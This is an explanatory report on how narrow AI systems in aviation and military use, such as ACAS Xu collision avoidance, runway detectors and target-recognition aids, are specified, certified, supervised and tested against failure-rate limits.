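# Narrow AI systems in military and aviation use: how they are tested, limited and supervised

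## What narrow AI systems do in aircraft and weapons, and why they are hard to certify

A narrow AI system uses AI for one bounded task, and the people who approve it judge it on that task alone. In aircraft and weapons, the task may be to warn of a collision, find a runway in a camera image or pick out vehicles on a sensor display. Most of these systems contain a machine-learning model, a function that engineers fit to example data instead of writing out as rules. Certifying a system means showing an authority, with documented evidence, that it is safe enough to use. This is hard even for a small model with a few thousand adjustable numbers and no ability outside its task, because the established methods for checking aviation software assume that someone wrote the behaviour down first.

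Different authorities oversee civil and military systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts safety rules for the EU. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. SAE International, an engineering association, publishes technical standards for aerospace and other industries, and EUROCAE, a European body, writes standards for aviation equipment. The US Department of Defense buys and approves its own aircraft and weapons under its own policies. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of major systems with typical users in realistic conditions.

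### Three examples

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. About once a second, it takes in seven numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft: that aircraft's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It then gives one of five advisories, either "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

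The original collision avoidance logic involves no learning. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how an optimisation method scores every advisory at 120 million points in the space of possible encounters, so that the system only has to look up the best one. The table of scores takes up more than 2 gigabytes, and the researchers wanted something under 120 megabytes for older certified avionics.

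Julian and colleagues replaced the table with neural networks. A neural network is a chain of simple calculations in which each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the positive sums to the next layer. Training starts from random weights, compares the network's scores with those in the table, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They penalized errors more heavily if they lowered the score of the best advisory or raised the score of a worse one, since these could change the advice. The resulting 45 small networks, each with about 11,000 weights and similar parameters, cut the storage by a factor of a thousand. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table (1.451 against 1.472 per 10,000 encounters) but slightly more reversals of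 the turn direction.

Averages like these can hide where a network goes wrong. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the most widely used ACAS Xu networks with the tables, point by point. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99% of cases where its entry was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of cases where it was a turn. An earlier, larger network by Julian and colleagues had preserved 90 to 94% of the turns, so the result depends heavily on which network is tested. A weak left turn in place of a strong one may do no harm, but a wrong advisory can also send the aircraft towards the intruder, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) points out. The logic in operational use still relies on the certified tables, while the networks remain a research substitute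 and a popular subject for attempts at mathematical proof.

The runway detector takes a camera image from an approach and returns a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the runway, and a confidence score. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which this is the first of three stages. Software then crops the image to the box, a second model finds the corners of the runway, and a geometric calculation turns the corners into the aircraft's position and orientation. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports eighteen approaches that pilots flew in Florida with such a camera system, made by the Swiss company Daedalean, which gives landing guidance without satellite navigation or equipment on the ground.

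An error in the first stage affects the stages after it. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, warn that the position estimate becomes unreliable if the crop leaves fewer than three corners visible. An autopilot that steers by a bad estimate can then make the next image worse. The failed landings in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) usually followed this pattern, with the aircraft oscillating severely and the runway leaving the camera's view. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, rated misleading output as catastrophic, the most severe category, for a related system that would steer an aircraft along the centre line after touchdown.

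The target-recognition aid helps a person who controls a weapon. It takes in images or other sensor readings and outputs a label, such as "target" or "not a target", again with a score. *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2018) divides the process into four steps: take a sensor reading, classify the object, judge whether the reading is reliable, and fire or hold fire. The aid takes over the second step and leaves the last two to the operator. A wrong "target" label can lead to an attack on civilians, and a wrong "not a target" label can leave a hostile vehicle free to attack.

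The operator is supposed to catch such errors. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) considers a weapon in which either the operator or the machine can block an attack, so protection of a site such as a hospital fails only if both misjudge it. This reduces the risk if their errors are independent, but they may not be. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) describes a user who has seen the correct option at the top of the list often enough to start selecting the top option automatically, especially under time pressure. An operator who does this adds very little to the machine's own check.

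### Misses, false alarms and confidence scores

A detector can fail in two ways. In a missed detection, or false negative, the object is there and the detector does not report it. In a false alarm, or false positive, the detector reports an object that is not there. Two ratios summarise these errors. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds:

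precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Scores for bounding boxes also depend on how closely a box must fit to count as correct, and they mean little without that rule. The usual measure of fit divides the area the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover together. Bougacha and colleagues trained a runway detector that reached an average precision, a combined score for precision and recall, of 0.97 out of 1 when the required overlap was one half. The same detector scored 0.81 on the same images when the required overlap was three quarters.

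A detector proposes many boxes around possible objects, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and discards those that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. A detector may also help its user avoid one kind of error but hardly help with the other. In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), people who searched images for armed individuals raised fewer false alarms when a detector assisted them, but they did not clearly become less likely to look at an armed person and judge that person harmless.

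In the detectors that Zouzou and colleagues studied, the confidence score is the product of two network outputs, one for whether a bounding box contains any object and one for what kind of object it is. That product isn't tied to how often the detector is correct, so a score of 0.9 can't be read as a 90% chance of being right. Zouzou and colleagues note that the score often overstates or understates the real uncertainty and carries no statistical guarantee. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) write in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that neural networks also tend to be too confident when they are wrong, and can fail even on inputs that resemble their training data.

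Engineers can improve on raw scores by calibrating them to match observed frequencies, so that about nine in ten outputs with a score of 0.9 are correct. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a network trained to produce calibrated uncertainty about where the runway's features lie in the image. However, calibration depends on the data as well as the model, so scores that matched the frequencies on clear days may not match them in haze.

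How far a label can be trusted also depends on how common the object is. In the classification task of *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), the given decision tree, used correctly, labels 87% of hostile cases and 4.6% of non-hostile cases as hostile. If half of all cases are hostile, about 95% of the "hostile" labels are right. If only one case in a hundred is hostile, then out of 10,000 cases the same method flags 87 of the 100 hostile ones and about 455 of the 9,900 others, so only 16% of the "hostile" labels are right. *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* gives a similar example, in which a sensor reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence. An operator might reasonably raise that figure to 90% over Kyiv and cut it to 0.01% over New York.

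### How aviation assures ordinary software

Civil aviation relies mainly on two standards. SAE's ARP4754 covers the development of whole aircraft systems. Engineers start from what the aircraft must do and break this down into requirements for each system, then for each piece of hardware or software. DO-178C, which RTCA (a US standards body) and EUROCAE produced together, covers the software. Both the FAA and EASA accept it. The more harm a failure could do, the more evidence developers must provide.

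In a simple invented example, the requirement reads, "The system shall sound a warning when the aircraft descends below 500 feet with the landing gear up." A designer turns this into a comparison of two inputs, and a programmer writes the few lines of code. Testers then try 499 and 501 feet, each with the gear up and with the gear down. Written links connect these steps, so an auditor can trace the requirement to the code and its tests, or trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests execute. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains something that nobody asked for.

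Much of the automation in service, including conventional autopilots and many air-defence systems, follows rules that engineers wrote. Faults in neural networks arise differently, so accidents involving rule-based systems are poor evidence about neural networks' error rates. They are still good evidence about supervision, because with either kind of system a person must watch a machine that is nearly always right and step in when it is wrong. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, warns that operators may trust AI too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

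### Where the chain breaks

In 2019 SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI. Its statement of concerns, published in April 2021 as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examines whether existing standards for software, hardware and systems are compatible with machine learning. It concluded that traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrast machine learning with conventional engineering, in which people design software that others can read and audit, and the source code traces back to functional requirements. In a machine-learning model, the low-level design comes out of the training process, and nobody can trace it directly to the model's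 intended function.

Narrow AI systems are hard to certify partly because their requirements are hard to write in full. A system may have to draw a box around a runway, but no one can define in terms of pixels what a runway looks like in every light and from every angle. Engineers therefore train the system on examples, which become part of its specification, so any gap in the examples is also a gap in the specification.

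Paul and colleagues tested small networks that estimate an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from simulated camera images. A network trained on afternoon images had an average squared error of 3.3 on other afternoon images and 68.9 on night images. Training on all conditions together reduced the night error to 15.7, still several times the daytime figure. A code review would not have found this problem, because the programs were the same and only the images differed.

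Tracing also fails. In the landing-gear example, an auditor can point to the line that contains the 500-foot figure. None of the 11,000 numbers in an ACAS Xu network stands for "intruder on the left", and changing any one of them may alter the advice in many unrelated encounters. Structural coverage, which is meant to expose untested behaviour, loses its value too. Every input passes through the whole network and exercises all of it to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe. They also warn that small differences in calculation can arise when engineers move a model from the powerful computers used for training to modest avionics hardware.

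If engineers freeze a trained model's weights before installation, similar inputs produce consistent outputs, as Bezzecchi and colleagues rightly insist. Researchers have already fitted learned software into the existing certification process for functions where a failure would do limited harm. Christensen and colleagues cite a classifier for runway signs as an example. Most learned functions are hard to certify because there is no complete statement of the correct output to test against, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all.

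ACAS Xu has a table that gives the right advisory for every point on the grid, so engineers can compare a network with it entry by entry and list each disagreement. Runway detectors and target-recognition aids have no such table, and designers of target-recognition aids must also expect an enemy to disguise what the sensor sees. The people who write the requirements for these two kinds of system have to decide in advance where and when the system will work, and what it must do there.

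## Defining the task, the operating conditions and the human role

Before gathering data or running tests, the developer of a narrow AI system has to write down what the system is for, where it will work and what the people around it will do. Every later result depends on this statement. For instance, a detector's low error rate on clear afternoons is weak evidence of how it will perform on night flights. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants for the intended function, the operating limits and the human role before discussing detailed routes to approval. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs autonomy in US weapons, sets a similar principle that military AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested across those uses.

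### What the system is for

For the runway detector, "find the runway" would be too vague, since an airport may have two runways side by side. A better version might read, "In each camera image from a final approach, draw a box around the runway that the crew has selected and give a confidence score, or report that this runway is not visible." Under this definition, a perfect box around the neighbouring runway counts as an error. The test set also needs images with no runway, because the detector must report those correctly too. The detector must also receive the crew's selection as an input, or the system can be used only at airports with a single runway.

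The statement should also list prohibited uses. EASA asks applicants, "What should the system not be used for?" A runway detector may draw the same high-confidence box around a runway whether it is empty, closed or blocked by a truck, and a pilot could easily take the box as a sign that it is safe to land. The developer should therefore prohibit using the detector to judge whether a runway is clear, and state this in the pilot's manual and training as well as the engineering documents.

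EASA also asks what decision or action the system may influence. A pilot can compare a box on a display with the view through the window. If the autopilot steers by the same box, an error moves the aircraft before anyone has checked it. The network may be identical in both cases, but the developer is making a different claim about it and needs different evidence.

### Writing the operational design domain

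The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. Developers usually begin by listing parameters and a range for each. The ranges below are invented examples for the runway detector.

| Parameter | Illustrative range | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.5 to 5 km | Size of the runway |
| Descent angle | 2.5 to 4 degrees | Shape of the runway |
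| Sideways offset | Up to 10 degrees either side | Slant of the runway's edges |
| Height of the sun | 18 degrees below the horizon to 60 above | Darkness, glare and shadows |
| Rain | 0 to 4 mm per hour | Drops on the lens, reflections from a wet surface |
| Visibility | At least 5 km | Contrast |
| Runway | Paved, 30 to 60 m wide, at least half of the markings intact | Features the network can use |
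| Camera | Clean lens, correct focus and exposure | Sharpness and brightness |

An operational design domain (ODD) includes both parameters with their ranges and the relations between those parameters, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, and they consider many of the relations almost impossible to define in advance.

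Some relations follow from simple geometry. Suppose the camera image is 2,000 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees. From 5 kilometres away, a runway 60 metres wide covers about 21 pixels, and one 30 metres wide covers about 10. If the network works only when the runway covers at least 15 pixels, it will not work on the narrower one until the aircraft is within about 3.5 kilometres. A width of 30 metres and a distance of 5 kilometres are each within their ranges, but the combination is not usable.

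This example also shows why EASA describes the operating conditions in two ways. The operational domain covers the whole system in terms a pilot would recognise, while the ODD describes the conditions for the AI part in finer detail. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest draft guidance, the two descriptions together substitute for the missing link from requirement to code. An auditor who can't trace an output to a rule can at least check that the output arose inside the declared boundaries.

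Developers are largely left to decide how to turn assumptions about the system into requirements for the AI part. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA sets objectives for this work but gives only limited guidance on how to do it. The gap is serious because these definitions are central to learning assurance, the planned evidence that the data, training and resulting model meet their requirements (Werner, 2025, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*).

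### Gaps inside the ranges

Suppose the developer records 600 approaches. All the approaches in rain are in full daylight, and all those at dusk or at night are in dry weather. The data cover the whole range of rain and the whole range of sun height, so checking each parameter separately would reveal no gap, even though the data include no approaches in rain at night, when runway lights reflect off the wet surface.

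Gaps like this are unavoidable once there are more than a few parameters. Dividing descent angle, sun height, rain, visibility and the state of the markings into four bands each gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations. If conditions stay constant during an approach, 600 approaches can cover at most 600 combinations, leaving at least 424 empty. Some combinations rarely occur, such as steady rain with unlimited visibility. But rain at night is common, so the developer must either record approaches in it or exclude it from the ODD.

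Drawing a tighter boundary around the data only partly solves the problem. The usual tool is a convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around the points on a graph. In the example, it would exclude heavy rain at night but still include light rain at dusk, even though neither condition was recorded.

Pai and Escorihuela (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, proposed building aviation ODDs around data, in contrast to the scenarios that developers of self-driving cars use. Christensen and colleagues go further and compute the region directly from recorded conditions. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point. An anchor gives any other condition a score, which is 1 at the anchor itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The method then combines the scores from all N anchors:

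α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Here x is the condition and α₁(x) is its score from the first anchor. If two nearby anchors each give 0.6, and the others give almost nothing, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition far from every anchor has a total close to 0. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its total reaches a threshold. The researchers use recorded conditions they had held back to set the threshold so that no more than a stated share of similar valid conditions, such as 10%, will wrongly fall outside. Anchors in well-covered areas reach further than isolated ones. If the developer also supplies conditions that must stay outside, the method shrinks the reach of nearby anchors until each of those conditions scores low enough.

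Christensen and colleagues tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an early version of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The correct operational design domain (ODD) was already known, so they could check the result. They built one region for each part, from 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states, and tested each region on a million points. Half of the points came from slightly widened parameter ranges, and half were recorded states with small random shifts.

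Nearly all the conditions that the method accepted belonged to the ODD, with precision above 0.99 at every threshold. Accepting every point would have given a precision of 0.789 for the vertical part and 0.738 for the horizontal. But the method also rejected many valid conditions. Up to the threshold for a 10% exclusion rate, recall ranged from 0.59 to 0.63 for the vertical part and from 0.46 to 0.66 for the horizontal, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of the valid region. The 10% exclusion rate applies only to conditions that resemble the recordings.

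In a further test, the researchers removed all records from one region and checked whether each method would exclude it. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points there. The new method accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% after the researchers marked points from the region as forbidden.

Excluding valid conditions is safer than including invalid ones, but a landing aid that rejects nearly half of all valid conditions would often be unavailable. Defining the valid region also gets harder with more dimensions, and the runway list above has eight entries. In an artificial five-dimensional example with sparse data, one fixed threshold combined with the method's default reach gave an overlap with the true region of at most 0.029 out of 1. A shorter reach raised it only to 0.591.

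The method also finds where data are dense, which is not necessarily where the system is safe. If test pilots made hundreds of approaches into blinding low sun, the computed ODD would include that condition even if the detector failed every time. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as one piece of evidence alongside expert judgement. They did not test the method on data that had shifted between development and operation.

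Military operating conditions include an opponent who wants the system to fail. The Department of Defense requires weapons with autonomous functions to work against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. Rain at night occurs by chance, but an enemy who learns that a target-recognition aid was not trained on vehicles under netting will use netting deliberately. The statement of operating conditions for such an aid therefore needs to list the decoys, camouflage and jamming it is supposed to withstand, along with terrain, range and sensor.

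Both fields also need a rule for what happens when a system leaves its stated conditions. In aircraft, a runtime monitor can detect this and reject the model's output. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits, the US directive requires it to end the engagement or ask the operator before continuing.

### EASA's levels of AI

The remaining part of the statement covers who does what. EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by the relationship between the system and its human user. The runway examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from EASA.

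| Level | Role of the AI | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts recorded images after a flight |
| 1 | Helps a person take in information, analyse it or decide | Draws a box on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Steers the autopilot while the pilot can take over |
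| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Lands a drone with nobody on board |

EASA published guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in 2024, including a worked example on Daedalean's visual landing system. Its June 2026 draft adds Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

mefby describes how the draft subdivides the upper three levels. Level 1A sharpens what a person perceives, and 1B helps the person choose. At 2A the AI helps the user towards the user's own goal, while at 2B the two share a goal and work as a team. A person at Level 3A steps in from a distance when the system raises an alert, and at 3B no human is involved. The largest step is from Level 2 to Level 3, where full authority passes to the AI.

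The levels rank a system's authority, not the harm it could cause. *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation-training publisher Halldale, quotes EASA as treating safety impact as an additional criterion, as it does for conventional systems. A pilot in haze can still hit the ground by following a wrong box on a Level 1 display, while a Level 3 system that moves cargo pallets in an empty hangar may put nobody at risk.

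### The US weapon categories

US policy classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the targets. These definitions come from the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, which the White House in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon lets the operator step in and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive classes it as a type of autonomous weapon because it will keep selecting targets if the operator does nothing, though it is often mistaken for a category between the other two.

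A semi-autonomous weapon can contain a lot of AI. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. The target-recognition aid counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator chooses the target. A weapon can also be autonomous with very little AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and attack enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s and arguably meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon.

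The two schemes can therefore rate the same machine very differently. For example, a drone might take off, navigate and search an area with no pilot, then wait for an operator to pick a target. Its flying would rank near the top of EASA's scale, but the weapon would count as semi-autonomous under US policy. Tests are still needed because neither label measures how often the machine is wrong.

The US classification also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can intervene. But according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still make the final decision to engage. The drone is therefore reportedly used as a semi-autonomous weapon, although it could act as an autonomous one. A change in orders or settings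 could make it an autonomous weapon without altering its sensors or its network. Tests that relied on an operator to catch the network's wrong labels would then no longer reflect how the drone performs.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that people read the US definition as covering only the munition. Software that merges sensor feeds, chooses targets and assigns drones to them can make the important decision before any drone takes off. CSIS wants the definition to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human action, whether in a munition or in the software that commands one. This fits the existing test, which depends on who selects the target. But CSIS would also include every agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include software that plans fuel deliveries. Extending the definition only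 to software that picks or assigns targets would address the problem with less paperwork.

### When the target group scatters

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group", which the Department of Defense defines as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. If an operator approves only a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, the weapon does not count as semi-autonomous.

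Just Security describes a case in which this distinction is hard to apply. Reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade sends a swarm of drones to strike it 20 minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to seek cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or how the commander would be held responsible if the drones hit an unlawful target.

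The answer should depend on whether a sensor has tracked each tank without a break. If it has, these are still the tanks the operator selected, however far apart they have moved. If the sensor lost them, the drones can only detect objects that look like tanks. At 30 kilometres per hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the search area could exceed 300 square kilometres and may contain tanks from other units, abandoned wrecks or even friendly vehicles. A drone that picks among them is selecting from a general class of objects within a boundary, which is hard to distinguish from autonomous target selection under the wording of the directive.

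The rule that a system must end an engagement or ask the operator when it would depart from the operator's intentions helps only after someone has defined what counts as departing from them. One commander may use "formation" to mean a group of tanks only while it stays together, while another may mean every tank that was in it, and software can't tell from the word alone which meaning was intended.

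A developer can make the approval testable by writing it like an operational design domain (ODD). For example, a commander might set the approval to expire after ten minutes, cover a circle of two kilometres around the last confirmed position, and apply only to vehicles that a sensor has tracked continuously. If any condition fails, the drone sends a request for a new decision, and if jamming blocks the radio, it breaks off. Testers could then scatter a group of vehicles on a range and check whether the drones comply.

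Selecting a target group in advance is less of a problem when the targets are unlikely to move. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones struck airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could identify and prioritise targets and adjust their flight after losing the radio signal. Parked aircraft do not usually disperse in the last minutes of an attack, so the drones probably found the same group the operators had selected.

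### Competing standards of human control

Governments have also adopted general standards for the human role. The US standard requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, compares this wording with that of allies. British policy from 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight", although a wider Ministry of Defence framework refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. In September 2025, 42 states supported meaningful human control in a joint statement to UN talks on autonomous weapons.

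On an ordinary reading, the three phrases differ in emphasis. A commander can exercise judgement before launch, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, without intervening afterwards. Oversight suggests that someone watches the system while it works, and control suggests that the person can still change what happens. A missile that nobody can recall might therefore meet the standard of judgement but not that of control. In practice the phrases are closer in meaning, as the British use of both "oversight" and "control" suggests. The Cove calls the US, UK and NATO wordings "siblings" because they rest on the same law of war. Under that law, commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions before attacking.

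In a 2016 statement, which Just Security cites, the US mission to the UN defended the vagueness of the US standard by arguing that the right level of human judgement changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, with few civilians nearby, while a planned strike on a city building may allow hours for checking. Requiring a person to approve every shot would make the ship's defence useless or lead the operator to press "approve" without looking, but a rule loose enough for the ship would be much too weak for the city strike.

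But "appropriate" is not a standard anyone can test. The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. An ally's AI model has recommended the target with a confidence of 0.94, the commander's legal officer has 30 seconds to advise, and the commander has to ask whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies. The strike goes well, but only because the commander invents a suitable procedure on the spot. If it had gone badly, an investigator would have had no written procedure to compare with the commander's actions.

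A US Senate committee tried to make the American phrase more concrete in its June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, and lists what the draft would require: supervision by operators, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Inspectors could use the list to check that these features exist, but not whether they are good enough. For example, a stop button that takes six seconds to work would count as a way to intervene, even if the weapon needs only three seconds to strike.

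Differences in context justify different rules for different weapons, but each weapon still needs a rule. The Cove proposes a published grid that combines the stage of targeting, the time available and the role of the AI, with a procedure for each combination. The ship and the city strike would then have different requirements, each fixed before the attack. For each system, developers and commanders would still need to state who decides, what information that person sees, how many seconds remain to stop the action and what the machine does if that person doesn't respond. EASA asks civil applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and this question applies equally well to weapons.

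## Setting a failure rate and calculating the testing it needs

After defining the task, the operating conditions and the human role, the developer needs a limit on how often the system may fail. In civil aviation, the worse the effect of a failure, the lower its permitted probability. Tests can confirm the looser limits directly, but confirming the strictest one would take hundreds of thousands of years of flying. Regulators have therefore never required such a test for ordinary software, though leaving it out is harder to justify for learned software.

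### Failure conditions and their probabilities

A failure condition is the effect that failures or errors have on the aircraft and the people in it, given the phase of flight and the conditions outside. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aircraft, sets no probability limit for failures without a safety effect. The other four classes have these limits:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
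|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ (reference only) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion |

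Each figure is an average, calculated by dividing the expected number of occurrences over the life of all aircraft of the type by their total flight hours. The limit applies to a failure condition rather than to a piece of equipment, so one runway detector can be subject to several limits. The effect may be minor if the detector's box disappears from the pilot's display in clear weather and a warning appears, but it is probably catastrophic if the autopilot follows a wrong box close to the ground.

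The strictest limit came from a rough estimate that British regulators made for Concorde. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to aircraft systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a failure condition at this limit has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. The limit is not excessive, because each aircraft has many such conditions.

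The FAA treats calculated probabilities as aids to judgement. An applicant who calculates a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ has not met the rule if experience shows that the failure can happen. The rule also doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability. By that principle, an aircraft can't depend on one unchecked network for a function whose failure would be catastrophic, however well the network performs in tests.

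### Why software has a level and no failure rate

Pumps and relays wear out, so engineers can run many copies and count the failures. Software fails on inputs or in situations that its developers handled wrongly, not from wear, and it will fail again whenever exactly the same circumstances recur. Engineers traditionally found such errors in simple systems by testing every case. Complex systems have too many cases, so the FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code.

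Design assurance level (DAL) A, the most rigorous, applies to software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition. Level B is for hazardous conditions, C for major, D for minor and E for those with no safety effect. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, counts 71 objectives in DO-178C for level A, 69 for B and 62 for C. The number of objectives that need an independent check falls more sharply, from 33 at level A to 21 at B and 8 at C.

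Rapita also prints 10⁻⁹ next to level A, which is easy to misread as meaning that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Nobody has measured that rate, and under DO-178C, developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes this passage to support its case against such rates. EASA takes a similar position in a reply to comments on a 2016 rule proposal, where it translates "extremely improbable", for development errors, into a level of confidence in the development process.

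This arrangement works best when the requirements are complete, because correcting every departure from them then produces correct software. A learned runway detector will still miss some runways even after the team has completed every planned step. Its errors are frequent enough to count, and that count is the most useful fact a certificate can give about the system. EASA therefore wants numerical bounds on generalisation, which is how well a model performs on new data from its operating conditions. Christensen and colleagues note that statistical tests alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, since no finite test set covers every input. They place the learned functions that already fit conventional assurance, such as the runway-sign classifier, at DAL C or below.

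### The zero-failure bound

If a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a 1% failure rate therefore has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 300 trials in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so 300 trials without a failure are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%.

To get a general rule, set the chance of a clean test to 5% and solve for p:

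(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A system with a failure rate above that bound would pass all n trials less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the tested system's failure rate is below the bound. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

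A test can continue after one failure if the developer planned for this possibility and does not change the system. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises to about 4.7/n for n trials, so showing that the rate is at most 1% takes about 470 trials instead of 300.

The same formula applies to hours of operation. A limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour needs 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft flying continuously would complete in about four months. A limit of 10⁻⁷ needs 30 million hours, and a limit of 10⁻⁹ needs 3 billion, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than 800 years to reach 3 billion hours. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508, as reproduced by Daniels and Tudor, also gives 3 billion hours at 95% confidence, and 4.6 billion at 99%.

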